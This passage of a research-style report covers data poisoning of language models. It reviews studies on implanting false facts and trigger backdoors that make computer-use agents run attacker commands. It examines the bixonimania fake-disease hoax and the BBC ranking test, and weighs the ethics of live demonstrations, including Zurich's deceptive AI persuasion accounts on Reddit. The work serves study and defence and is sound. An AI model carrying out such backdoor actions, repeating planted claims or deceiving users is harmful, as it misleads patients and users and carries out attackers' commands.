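where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. If the number of poisoned documents stays fixed while the corpus grows, ε shrinks and the damage shrinks with it. By this law, a few hundred documents would have a negligible effect on a large model's general quality even if they had taught it a backdoor.

A simple theory would give an exponent a of 2. A fully trained clean model is at a minimum of its loss (the average penalty for wrong predictions). A small share of poison moves the weights in proportion to ε, and near a minimum the loss rises with the square of that movement. But the fitted exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues prove, for a simplified mathematical model, that such exponents can arise when much of the useful information is in rare, extreme examples. A training process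 that limits the influence of these examples keeps out some poison but also loses some of that information. They offer this as a possible explanation for the results in language models.

### Claims that compete with true pages

Implanting a specific false fact generally takes more documents than the gibberish backdoor did. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that models typically began to treat an implanted fact as true after fine-tuning on 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Less plausible facts took more. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a test of 40 false facts on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The rate at which the model accepted them rose from 8% with one document per fact to 28% with 100, but only to 32% with 500.

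In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued the pretraining of existing models on true and false versions of the same facts, varying the proportion of false versions. When that proportion was between 50% and 100%, more than 55% of the responses changed from the correct version to the false one. The models had no broad loss of performance, so a general test would again have missed most of the change.

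The paper calls 50% to 100% "moderate" poisoning. On the web, that would require at least as many false pages as true ones on a subject, which is feasible for an obscure village but hardly feasible for vaccines. According to Kowatek, the medical topics in Alber and colleagues' experiment averaged well over 200,000 mentions each in the data. The 2,000 articles they planted still increased the rate of harmful answers. Planted text can therefore make errors more common even when there is far too little of it to replace the usual answer.

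*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports experiments with contradictory training data in models of up to about 3 billion parameters. The models tended to favour correct answers when the errors followed no predictable pattern, but had no such preference when the false answers all followed one consistent rule. In pretraining, a consistent falsehood is as easy to predict as a consistent truth. Accurate pages usually have an advantage because they are numerous and agree with each other, while mistakes vary. Planted pages that all make the same claim also have the advantage of consistency.

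### Direct answers and later decisions

Most of these experiments test whether a model has learned a false fact by asking the model about it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) also tested what happens when something else depends on the fact. They trained eight models, the largest with 48 billion parameters, on false statements about capital cities, for example that Berlin is the capital of France. They trained another set of models with true statements in the same positions.

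The researchers then used the models' answers in a guessing game. A simple program picks a country's capital from eight city cards, using only a model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital is one of four named cities. The program always follows the same rule, so any change in its choices must come from the model's answers.

When asked directly, the poisoned models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of cases. In the game, the false capital's share of the choices rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points compared with the models trained on true statements. Overall accuracy fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, partly because the program also picked cities unrelated to the planted claim. A false answer to a direct question therefore does not reliably indicate how far the falsehood will spread into other tasks. Direct questions can also miss the effects of poisoning.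 At a lower dose, two small models made more wrong choices in the game even on some facts they still got right when asked directly.

The training data contained a far higher share of false statements than is likely on the web. In the smaller Qwen models, they made up 21% to 35% of the training tokens. The experiment shows what happens after a model learns a falsehood, but does not estimate how many web pages it would take to teach it one.

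Tian and Rizoiu also tried to repair one of their models by training it on the correct capitals. When the false statements had originally replaced the true ones, the repaired model preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but its accuracy in the game was 10.8%. Random guessing gives 12.5%, and clean models given the same correction reached 88.4%. When the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, the repaired model scored 82.7% in the game and showed no consistent disadvantage against clean models. A web campaign could rarely create the first situation, because false statements on the web normally appear alongside true ones.

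A second test used real misinformation. In January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during the Australian bushfires. Police had in fact taken various kinds of legal action against 183 people and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained a Qwen model on 100 passages based on the false posts, which made up about 1.8% of the training tokens in that stage. The paper's main text and appendix name different versions of the model. The researchers trained other copies on corrected posts or on neutral text, with three runs each, and asked every copy 12 open questions about the fires.

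The models trained on the false posts produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183. Others changed it, for example to 13 arrests, so a search for "183" alone would miss more than half of the false answers. Tian and Rizoiu then varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that mentioned arrests for arson led to the false claim in 58% to 67% of answers, regardless of the number, and passages that mentioned charges never did.

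### Later training and larger models

Fine-tuning a model into an assistant can remove most of a preference planted during pretraining. Graf and colleagues fine-tuned their models on clean conversations and safety examples, then repeated the test of brand preferences. About 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model, and less than 15% in the two largest. The model with 1.3 billion parameters had shifted by 19 points after pretraining with the highest dose, but after fine-tuning it was only 2.6 points from a clean model. These results suggest that an advertiser who got brand praise into a training corpus might see little of it in the finished chatbot.

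Backdoors can be more durable. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then put them through several stages of clean training to make them agents that operate a computer. The backdoor made an agent run a command chosen by the attacker when a trigger appeared. All three models received the same amount of poison, 0.1% of 100 billion training tokens. After the clean training, the more effective of two kinds of trigger worked 13% of the time in the smallest model, 52% in the middle one and 93% in the largest. The other kind worked only about 10% of the time in the largest model.

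These rates count a prompt as a success if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts. This is a sensible measure of danger because an attacker may get many chances, but the rate for a single attempt is lower. Clean models never produced the command, and poisoned models almost never did without the trigger. The poisoned models also scored close to clean models on ordinary tests.

The team also tried much smaller doses in the largest model, using the less effective kind of trigger. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the corpus, the backdoor worked on 1.4% of prompts. A dose 20 times larger worked on only 0.8%, a difference the researchers attributed to chance because they ran each dose only once. The 2,500 documents produced a much weaker backdoor than the one in the 250-document study. The two experiments differed in several ways, including the later training, but the comparison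 suggests that 250 documents may not be enough for every behaviour.

In these two experiments, larger models lost more of a planted brand preference but kept more of a backdoor. One plausible reason is that clean fine-tuning trains a model to answer questions impartially, which works against a bias, but never includes the backdoor's trigger. The experiments also differed in their poisoned data and later training, and nobody has yet varied these one at a time.

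Evidence on larger models comes mostly from fine-tuning. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that poisoned fine-tuning data could shift a model's attitude towards a chosen target even after the data was filtered, in tests on four models including OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The largest model in the pretraining experiments described here had 13 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but note that frontier models are orders of magnitude larger than theirs and that developers now often add a stage of high-quality text between pretraining and fine-tuning. It is unknown whether the effects of planted text persist through that stage.

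## The invented disease bixonimania, a demonstration on the open web

In 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, the Gothenburg researcher mentioned earlier, tested what happens when someone plants a false claim on the real web, which laboratory experiments cannot show. She used bixonimania, an invented eye condition that supposedly gave people sore eyes and pink eyelids after too much blue light from screens. Her team wrote two posts on the blogging site Medium and two preprints, which are research papers put online before other scientists review them. Several chatbots soon described the condition as real, and a medical journal later published an article that did the same.

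Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that the idea came from teaching. Most of her students were in medicine or other health subjects, and few understood how developers build language models. She wanted a case that left "breadcrumbs" through the whole system. In N1's *How a scientist of Bosnian origin tricked artificial intelligence* (2026), she also describes the experiment as a comment on people who have forgotten to be sceptical.

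| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | The name begins to circulate online |
| April 2024 | Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT treat the condition as real |
| 26 April 2024 | The April preprint goes online |
| 6 May 2024 | The May preprint goes online |
| 27 November 2024 | A journal article cites the May preprint |
| 30 March 2026 | The journal retracts the article |
| 7 April 2026 | The journal Nature reports on the experiment |
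| 10 April 2026 | The preprint server withdraws the May preprint |

### The clues in the preprints

The April preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024), claims that a program can recognise the disease from images of eyelids with 92% accuracy. The May preprint, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), describes a trial in which participants spent up to 12 hours a day under a blue lamp.

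The authors are also fictional. Osmanovic Thunström translates the lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, as "the Lying Loser". He supposedly worked at Asteria Horizon University in Nova City, California, but neither exists. The preprints credit their funding to "the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in advanced trickery", among others, and the April preprint thanks a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab on the USS Enterprise. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, an article on Nurse.org, explains that the disease's name is also a clue, because only psychiatry uses the ending "-mania" and no genuine eye condition would have it.

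Both preprints also disclose the invention. The results section of *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* includes the words "this entire paper is made up", and the May preprint's methods section refers to "fifty made-up individuals".

These admissions appear only in the body of the papers, not in the abstracts, which search engines and databases often display. The April abstract has no jokes, though a physicist might notice that it gives the wavelength of blue light as 500–700 nanometres, which is green to red. The May abstract mentions people with Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z, but the real scale runs from I to VI. The May title ends with "an RCT with an r-BS design", which Osmanovic Thunström explains as "a real BS design".

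Tangermann writes in the Futurism article *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that virtually anybody who looked through the papers would have spotted the hoax. That is fair, but someone who read only the April abstract could easily have missed it.

### What the chatbots answered

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* repeats several chatbot answers that Nature published. In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might match it. Nurse.org adds that Gemini advised people to see an ophthalmologist.

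According to the same Nurse.org article, Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, told a user that 90,000 people worldwide had the disorder. The April preprint claims that it affects about 1 person in 90,000, which would be 90,000 people in a world population of roughly 8.1 billion. Perplexity may have done this calculation, or the article may have misreported a simpler answer, but the number very probably comes from the planted texts.

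The wording of the question affects how much an answer proves. A chatbot asked about bixonimania by name may accept the premise, as with the question about the square doughnut, so Copilot could have produced its sentence without drawing on any text about the disease. Gemini's mention of blue light is better evidence that it drew on such text, unless the user mentioned blue light first. Smithsonian magazine reports that some of the questions were about excess eyelid colour caused by blue light, which is most of the definition of bixonimania.

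Osmanovic Thunström also described symptoms to the chatbots without naming the disease. They first suggested ordinary explanations such as conjunctivitis and allergies. After she ruled these out and mentioned long hours at a screen and an interest in blue-light glasses, they suggested other conditions, including hyperpigmentation (darkened skin), and eventually bixonimania.

A patient with red eyelids was therefore unlikely to hear about the disease after one question. However, the chatbots could not have taken the name from what Osmanovic Thunström told them, so these conversations are the best evidence that the planted texts had reached them. She does not say in the interview when they took place.

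It is unclear how many patients received the false diagnosis. Nurse.org claims in its headline that ChatGPT gave it "to Thousands", but the article only has figures on how many people use ChatGPT for health information in general.

### The journal article and its retraction

*Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), published in the peer-reviewed journal Cureus, describes a study of 250 patients in India with dark skin around the eyes. The researchers found that patients with more severe darkening spent more time looking at screens. In discussing possible causes, they described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition linked to blue light, and added that research on the mechanism was under way. They cited the May preprint, which reported an invented trial, to help explain their finding about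 screen time.

*Quo Vadis?* (2026), a paper on AI in scientific discovery, attributes the spread among researchers to their reliance on AI-generated text. That may be right, but the article itself offers little evidence for it. The May abstract describes bixonimania as recently identified, links it to blue light and says the mechanisms need further research. Banchhor and colleagues' sentence makes the same three points in the same order. They could have found the preprint with a search engine and read only the abstract, or a chatbot could have summarised the abstract for them.

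Cureus retracted the article 16 months after publishing it. *Retraction* (2026) states that the editors lost confidence in the work because three of its references were irrelevant, including one to a fictitious disease. The notice does not mention AI, and it states that the authors disagree with the decision. Tangermann reports that the journal acted after Nature contacted it.

Some accounts exaggerate how much the preprints were cited. Nurse.org reports that the article cited both, but the article's reference list includes only the one from May. Smithsonian magazine reports that "some scientists" cited the preprints but doesn't identify any other article.

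Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, because a peer-reviewed journal had mentioned it. This is plausible, particularly for chatbots that search the web, but she offers no comparison of chatbots' answers before and after the citation.

The server's record, *Withdrawn* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), gives "fabricated and non-authentic content" as the reason for removing the May preprint. L'Indipendente (2026) reported that the blog posts and both papers were gone by 13 April 2026. The May preprint had been online for almost two years.

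### How chatbots answer now

In March 2026, shortly before Nature published its report, ChatGPT told the journal that bixonimania was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label". Tangermann reports that a few days later ChatGPT described the disease as real. Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn’t Exist* adds that ChatGPT sometimes called it a "proposed subtype" and that Copilot called it "not widely recognized". OpenAI told Nature that its technology had become better at providing safe and accurate medical information.

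Developers have since released several new models, which these reports do not cover. A chatbot that searches for bixonimania today can find many news articles about the hoax. A correct answer therefore shows that it can find a well-known debunking, which is much easier than recognising an invented disease that nobody has exposed yet.

### Did the claim arrive through training or search?

Osmanovic Thunström attributes the answers about bixonimania mainly to Common Crawl and training. Gadget Review also blames poisoned training data. The dates make this explanation unlikely for the answers from April 2024.

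La Nación (2026) reports that the name first appeared in March 2024, and the April preprint cites a Medium page as accessed on 30 March. The server received the preprint on 15 April and posted it on 26 April. A chatbot answering before 26 April could have drawn only on the Medium posts or on the question itself. Even at the end of April, the planted texts were only a few weeks old, while the fastest of the 2026 models compared earlier took two to three months from cutoff to release.

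The small number of texts also makes it less likely that the chatbots learned the name in training. Osmanovic Thunström had expected chatbots not to mention it because it had so few mentions online. In the fine-tuning experiments, implanting a false fact typically took thousands of documents. Common Crawl may not have collected the pages. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) quotes the organisation's main crawl engineer, who describes its share of the web as "very, very small".

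A search engine can return a claim that appears on only one page. Bixonimania was also a data void, a topic with few reliable pages, so the planted texts, like the doughnut page, had little competition.

Retrieval is the better explanation for the early answers, although it is less certain for some chatbots than for others. Copilot was part of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Columbia Journalism Review cites Perplexity's promise that its content comes from the web in real time, and OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT chooses when to search. The magazine found that chatbots are inconsistent about when they search, so ChatGPT may have answered some questions about bixonimania without searching. This inconsistency could also explain why its answer changed in March 2026, but a model can give different answers to the same question without searching.

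Training is a more plausible explanation for later answers than for early ones. By 2026 the preprints and the Cureus article had been online long enough for developers to include them in the training data for new models. The same chatbot could have found the disease through a web search in 2024 and learned it in training by 2026.

Osmanovic Thunström deliberately planted the texts and meant them to influence language models, so the case meets the first two tests for data poisoning. The published accounts provide no evidence that it meets the third, so it is accurately described as attempted data poisoning. It probably also succeeded as retrieval poisoning in the April 2024 answers.

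Whichever route was involved, a small team got a false medical claim into the answers of several major chatbots with two blog posts and, at most, two preprints. Neither the developers' filters nor the jokes in the text prevented this, and a journal's reviewers also missed the false reference. Jonathan Goodman and Mariam Rashid, social scientists at the University of Cambridge, argue in Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* that people need to think more critically about whom they trust, which is sensible advice in either case.

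### Weaknesses of the experiment

Osmanovic Thunström consulted doctors and patients about limiting harm. She does not describe a control condition. The team could have asked the chatbots about a second invented disease whose name it had never published. If the chatbots had described that disease just as confidently, their answers about bixonimania would be weak evidence that the planted texts had influenced them. A version of the preprints without jokes would have shown whether those clues made any difference.

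The team also published its texts within a few weeks of each other, which makes their effects hard to separate. Osmanovic Thunström thought a university and a named researcher would make the claim more credible to a model. Nurse.org describes a study of 20 language models that gives this idea some support. The models elaborated on false information more often when it looked like a clinical paper or a hospital discharge note than when it looked like a social media post. The bixonimania experiment included no such comparison.

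The published accounts also mostly quote single sentences from the chatbots without the full question, and they do not report how many attempts it took to get them. ChatGPT reversed its answer within a few days, so one answer proves little. Researchers can't repeat the early tests because the companies have since changed their products and the hoax is now famous.

Saved conversations from April 2024 could still settle how the early answers arose, if they show the date, the product and any linked pages. Knowing the model's training cutoff would also help, because a model whose training data ended before March 2024 cannot have learned the name in training.

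To investigate the later answers, researchers could test models with downloadable weights, since a saved copy does not change. They could run a 2025 model without web access and ask it what bixonimania is, then ask about an invented name that nobody has published. A model guessing from the "-mania" ending would probably describe a psychiatric disorder. One that mentioned pink eyelids and blue light unprompted almost certainly learned about the disease in training. That result would apply only to the model tested, and ChatGPT might still have relied on search.

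## How to judge whether a demonstration is ethical

A live demonstration puts a false claim where people who never agreed to take part may read it and act on it. Ethics boards and journal editors must decide whether that is acceptable, as must developers when a researcher reports a weakness found this way. They can take most of the questions they need from existing rules for computing research and for studies that deceive participants.

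### Rules from computing research and psychology

In 2010 the US Department of Homeland Security set up a commission on the ethics of computing research. Bit by Bit's *Four principles*, a chapter of a textbook on social research, attributes this partly to ethical failures by computer security researchers. Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues (2012) published the resulting guidance as *The Menlo Report*. It extends the Belmont Report, the 1979 guide behind US rules on medical and behavioural research, and has four principles:

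- Respect for persons: people take part voluntarily, and researchers also consider those who are not the target of a study but feel its effects.
- Beneficence: researchers reduce probable harm and increase probable benefit.
- Justice: no group carries an unfair share of the burden.
- Respect for law and public interest: researchers check which laws and contracts apply, are open about their methods and answer for what they do.

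US regulations protect "human subjects", meaning living people about whom a researcher collects data, either by interacting with them or by obtaining their private information. The bixonimania team collected its answers from chatbots, so a review board that applied the definition literally could conclude that the study had no human subjects, even though patients might read the same answers. Dittrich and colleagues recommend asking instead whether the research could harm people. That is the right test for a live demonstration, because the people at risk are nearly always outside the study.

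Separate rules apply to research that deceives participants. *The Menlo Report* summarises the US regulations of the time, which allowed a review board to waive informed consent if the study involved no more than minimal risk, the waiver would not harm participants' rights or welfare, the research was impracticable without it, and participants received further information afterwards where appropriate. The current regulations, in the US health department's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), exempt some brief and harmless behavioural experiments. If the researchers deceive participants, the exemption applies only if those participants agreed in advance to being misled.

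The American Psychological Association's code, which Open Textbooks for Hong Kong reproduces, allows deception only if the study's value justifies it and no effective honest method is feasible. It prohibits deceiving people about research likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. Psychologists must explain the deception as early as they can, and no later than the end of data collection.

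People who read a chatbot's answer have not enrolled in a study, so researchers cannot ask for their consent or explain the deception to each of them. Whether a live demonstration is ethical therefore depends heavily on whether the researchers keep the risk minimal and tell the public afterwards.

The US regulations do not count journalism about specific individuals as research. A journalist who plants a false claim may therefore have no ethics board to consult, but the claim reaches chatbots the same way a researcher's would, so the same ethical questions apply.

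### Nine questions for a reviewer

The order of the questions matters because an early answer can end the review. If a contained experiment would be enough, for example, reviewers don't need to discuss how to take down the false pages.

#### 1. Is a live test needed?

A researcher who wants to run a live test should be able to name something it would show that a contained test would not. If the question is how a model learns from text, a contained experiment is both safer and more informative. It also lets researchers study claims that nobody could responsibly publish on the web as a test. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) describes an experiment that planted the claim that aspirin treats cancer in the weights of a laboratory model, after which the model's answers on related points moved towards the falsehood.

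A live test is more useful when the question is whether a commercial chatbot, a preprint server or a journal would let false text through. Even then, a suitable falsehood may already be online. Retraction Watch (2025) describes "Tin Man Syndrome", a condition in which the heart is in the abdomen, made up as a joke for a 2015 April Fools' paper. A researcher could ask chatbots about it without inventing anything. This would give the researcher less control, since other people may have copied or discussed the joke for years, but it would add no new false text to the web.

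#### 2. How harmful is the claim if someone believes it?

The reviewer should imagine a reader whom the demonstration could seriously harm. If the demonstration invents an eye complaint, that reader might be someone with the first signs of a serious eye disease who buys blue-light glasses and puts off seeing a doctor. Dittrich and colleagues ask researchers to prepare for harms that are unlikely but severe. They also weigh the risk to individuals against the benefit to society, so publicity for the researcher doesn't count as a benefit.

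The principle of justice also applies, because people who ask a chatbot about their eyes when they can't easily see a doctor carry more of the risk than people who later read about the experiment in the news. If the claim concerns a real person, that person should agree to it first.

#### 3. Can a reader tell that it is false?

A disclosure only protects people who see it. The reviewer should check whether it appears in the title and abstract when they are read on their own, and whether a chatbot includes it when summarizing the full text. The researcher can test this before publication by giving the draft to several chatbots in private sessions, with training on conversations turned off. If the summaries leave out the disclosure, the reviewer should judge the risk as if the text had no disclosure.

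#### 4. Who was consulted, and who approved it?

An adviser can warn a researcher, but stopping a study takes a body with authority over it. HHS rules require a review board to have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are non-scientific and one with no other connection to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest may not take part in a review. Advisers the researcher has chosen aren't as independent.

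*The Menlo Report* also warns that boards without technical expertise may wrongly exempt a risky computing study. The researcher therefore has to explain the risks to the board.

Researchers cannot ask every future chatbot user for consent, but a platform's owner may sometimes be able to give it on their behalf. For a fake preprint, an editor at the preprint server could agree to the test in confidence and remove the paper if something went wrong. Telling one editor would not affect the test of the chatbots, though it would rule out testing the server's own checks.

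#### 5. How little content is enough?

The researcher should start by planting the smallest amount of text that could give a result, and check the chatbots before adding more. Once a chatbot has repeated the claim, the researcher needs a separate reason for each further text. Wanting to see whether the effect gets worse is a weak reason unless the researcher has planned a comparison.

#### 6. Who watches for spread?

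One named person should regularly search chatbots' answers, citation indexes and other websites for the claim, and should have a list of people to contact if it spreads. Using an invented name in the claim makes the search easier, because any mention of that name probably originated with the test.

The 1982 version of the psychologists' code, which Athabasca University's *Principle H* quotes, gives researchers who delay their explanation "a special responsibility to monitor the research" and prevent damage. The association has since replaced that version, but the reasoning still holds, because only the people behind a hoax know what to look for while it remains secret.

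#### 7. When does it stop?

The plan should include an end date and a list of events that would stop the test early. The list should include a citation in a genuine research paper and any sign that a patient has acted on the claim. US regulations require at least yearly review of studies that go before a full board. Yearly review is too slow for a test on the open web, where a search engine can pick up a page within a day.

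#### 8. How will the public and the developers find out?

The deadline psychologists use, the end of data collection, also suits live demonstrations. The notice should appear at the planted page's address, where anyone who follows a link from a chatbot will see it. If it appears only in a newspaper article, many of those readers will miss it.

Researchers should tell developers before publishing if the published account would help others copy the method. Dittrich and colleagues point out that malicious people may exploit a newly published weakness faster than anyone can fix it. This is a reason to delay publication briefly and leave out operational detail, but the false claim should still be taken down in the meantime.

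#### 9. How will the researcher withdraw the material?

The reviewer should settle this before publication, because the researcher may lose control of the text afterwards. Preprints.org hosted both bixonimania papers, and according to its guide *Withdrawing Your Preprint*, only editors and advisory board members can withdraw a paper once it is online. The withdrawal record for *Bixonimania* shows that the May preprint also carried an open licence, which lets anyone copy and redistribute it.

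A server can withdraw a paper without deleting it. According to *Preprint withdrawals* (2023), the biology server bioRxiv keeps withdrawn papers readable but stamps "Withdrawn" on every earlier version and adds the word to the title so that it appears in search results. For a hoax, this is usually better than deletion, because someone who follows an old citation finds the correction. Either way, copies may remain in web archives.

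### Three demonstrations compared

In early 2026 Lily Ray, a search engine specialist, tipped off the BBC journalist Thomas Germain that companies were getting chatbots to repeat articles from their own websites. He tested this by publishing an article on his personal site that ranked technology journalists by hot dog eating skill. He put himself first and cited a South Dakota contest that never took place. Germain says in an interview with Scientific American, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours.

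Germain decided not to call himself the best technology reporter because he thought that might be unethical. The real journalists on his list had given permission, and he invented the others. According to Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*, almost nobody searches for the subject he chose. Its obscurity kept the risk low but also made the test easy, so the result is weak evidence about subjects that many reliable pages cover.

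The table compares his test with bixonimania and with the 250-document pretraining study by Souly and colleagues.

| Question | Bixonimania | Pretraining study | BBC test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live test needed? | Yes, to see whether public chatbots would filter out the claim | No, and the team ran none | Yes, to test commercial search products |
| Harm if believed | Minor for most people, serious for someone who delays treatment | None to the public | Almost none |
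| Can a reader tell? | Yes from the full papers, hardly from the April abstract | The public never saw the text | The subject is a hint |
| Consulted or approved | Physicians and patients consulted | No outsiders exposed | The real journalists agreed |
| Amount | Two blog posts and two preprints | Up to 500 documents per model, all in the laboratory | One article, plus a second on another subject |
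| Watching for spread | The team questioned chatbots, but a journal citation stood for 16 months | Not needed | Germain checked the chatbots |
| End | About two years after the first answers | End of the experiment | Disclosure within weeks |
| Public and developers told | Nature's report in April 2026 | The published paper | A BBC article, and direct contact with the companies |
| Withdrawal | The server withdrew the May preprint after Nature's report | Nothing on the web to withdraw | Chatbots still repeated the claims after disclosure |

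The pretraining study raises few of these concerns because its false text stayed in the laboratory. The researchers still had to consider whether publishing the result would help attackers, as in most security research.

Germain's test does well on the early questions but less well on the last. He also published an article about traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. It named invented officers and the police departments they supposedly worked for. When the host searched for them during the interview, Google's AI summary listed a sergeant in Portland and an officer in Miami. The names were ordinary enough that a real officer might share one. The harm would be slight, but Germain could have avoided it by inventing the cities too.

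The hot dog claim also persisted after it was debunked. Business Insider reporter Katie Notopoulos later published a rival ranking with herself at the top, but the chatbot she was trying to influence still named Germain as champion. Germain suspects that his BBC article contributed, because it repeated the claim while explaining that it was false. If so, the title and first sentence of a debunking should say that the claim is false, because a summary is most likely to pick up those parts.

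Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that, for the bixonimania experiment, her team spoke to physicians, patients and anyone else who could help make it "as nondamaging as possible". Press coverage also mentions an ethics consultant. In the interview, she does not describe a review board's approval or what the team changed after these conversations. A reviewer would want both in writing, since *The Menlo Report* calls for researchers to document their ethical evaluations as well as their data.

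She also says that she "sprinkled a tiny, little bit" of text and ran no mass campaign, and four texts is very few. But chatbots were already treating the disease as real in April 2024, before the team posted the May preprint that the journal article cited. If the team had seen the April answers by then, it already had its main result. Stopping there would have kept the disease out of the journal, or at least left the article without that preprint to cite.

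### Experiments on people who had not agreed

Two other studies show the consequences of testing a community without its permission. Neither was about data poisoning, but in both, researchers planted deceptive material in a community that depends on trust.

In 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota sent flawed patches (proposed code changes) to the volunteers and engineers who maintain Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. The patches looked like small repairs but would have introduced security weaknesses, and Wu and Lu wanted to find out whether reviewers would notice. They wrote that they pointed out each flaw before anyone merged the code, and that the university's review board had decided the project was not human research.

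The maintainers disagreed with the researchers about who the subjects were. In April 2021, Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, blocked contributions from the University of Minnesota, and maintainers rechecked its earlier patches for other deliberate flaws. Wu and Lu apologised and withdrew the paper, which a leading security conference had accepted. Their safeguard had probably kept the bad code out of Linux, but it did not prevent the study from taking up maintainers' time or bringing their colleagues' honest work under suspicion.

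University of Zurich researchers used AI-run accounts to test how well language models persuade people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. For some comments, another model first inferred the recipient's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts.

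In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers argue that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that they read every comment to check for harm before posting it, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but called the risks minimal and the insights important.

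Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they were talking to humans, and whether the forum could work if they didn't. *A case for ethical and transparent research experiments* quotes a statement that others were affected too, including the groups whose members the AI impersonated and other researchers, who lose public trust.

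404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that an ethics committee called the Zurich study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its decisions were not legally binding. According to iAfrica, the team falsely told the AI models in their instructions that the users had given informed consent. That should worry a reviewer more than the broken forum rule, because it suggests that the team knew consent mattered and worked around it.

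The claim that the study was impossible without secrecy is also weaker than it sounds. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them first. They pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on its members. A copy can't show how real users respond to a new comment, so it would not have fully answered the Zurich team's question. But the team never asked the moderators what they would allow, and the chance of a refusal doesn't make asking impracticable.

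The Zurich researchers decided not to publish their results. As in Minnesota, they lost the community's trust and most of the benefit that was supposed to justify the deception.

Bixonimania differs from both. Osmanovic Thunström did not single out individuals or argue with them under a false identity, and no volunteers had to review her posts, apart from whoever screened the preprints. But a patient who heard about bixonimania from a chatbot in 2024 has probably never been told that it was made up, whereas the Reddit users could learn afterwards exactly which comments were fake because the moderators published the list of accounts.

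### The case against live demonstrations

The most serious objection to the bixonimania experiment is that the clues in its papers could not protect chatbot users if the chatbots missed them. The clues could warn someone who opened a preprint, but a patient who asked a chatbot saw only the chatbot's summary. The experiment was designed to test whether chatbots would detect such clues, so a reviewer should have asked for another safeguard that would work if they did not.

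The experiment also damaged the literature. Banchhor and colleagues should have read what they cited, but they and their readers had no part in the experiment. Anyone who relied on their article before the retraction had no warning. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that other authors had probably cited the fake paper too, and that she hoped reviewers had caught it. It would have been better to assign someone to check.

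Hoaxes can also last longer than their creators plan for. In 2025, ten years after the Tin Man joke, the journal Medicine published a supposedly genuine case report of the condition. Retraction Watch reported on it on 15 August, and a week later the journal retracted it, together with five other papers that shared authors with it. The author admitted that the case was fake. The joke's creators could hardly have foreseen this, but anyone who invents a disease now has this example to learn from.

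Finally, the bixonimania preprints stayed up for about two years. Reuther (2026), in *Fake Diseases and Fake Papers*, asks whether the team should have left them online. A possible defense is that the team wanted to follow the claim through the whole system, and ending early would have missed the journal citation, perhaps the most alarming result, which appeared only in November 2024. But this meant leaving a hazard in place to see who else it would mislead. After the citation, the team had even less to gain from staying silent, yet the preprints remained online for another 16 months.

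### The case for live demonstrations

Supporters can reply that warnings without a live demonstration had achieved little. Alber and colleagues had demonstrated medical poisoning in the laboratory, yet ChatGPT was still calling bixonimania real in 2026. Germain says everyone he interviewed considered the weakness he tested entirely predictable. Google and OpenAI told him they already knew about it and were working on it. In his view, the problem got more attention only after someone called them out.

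Live cases also reveal failures that laboratory experiments on a contained model can't, such as a journal's reviewers accepting a reference to a disease studied at a university that doesn't exist. Smithsonian magazine quoted Alex Ruani, a misinformation researcher at University College London who took no part in the project, calling it "a master class" on how misinformation operates.

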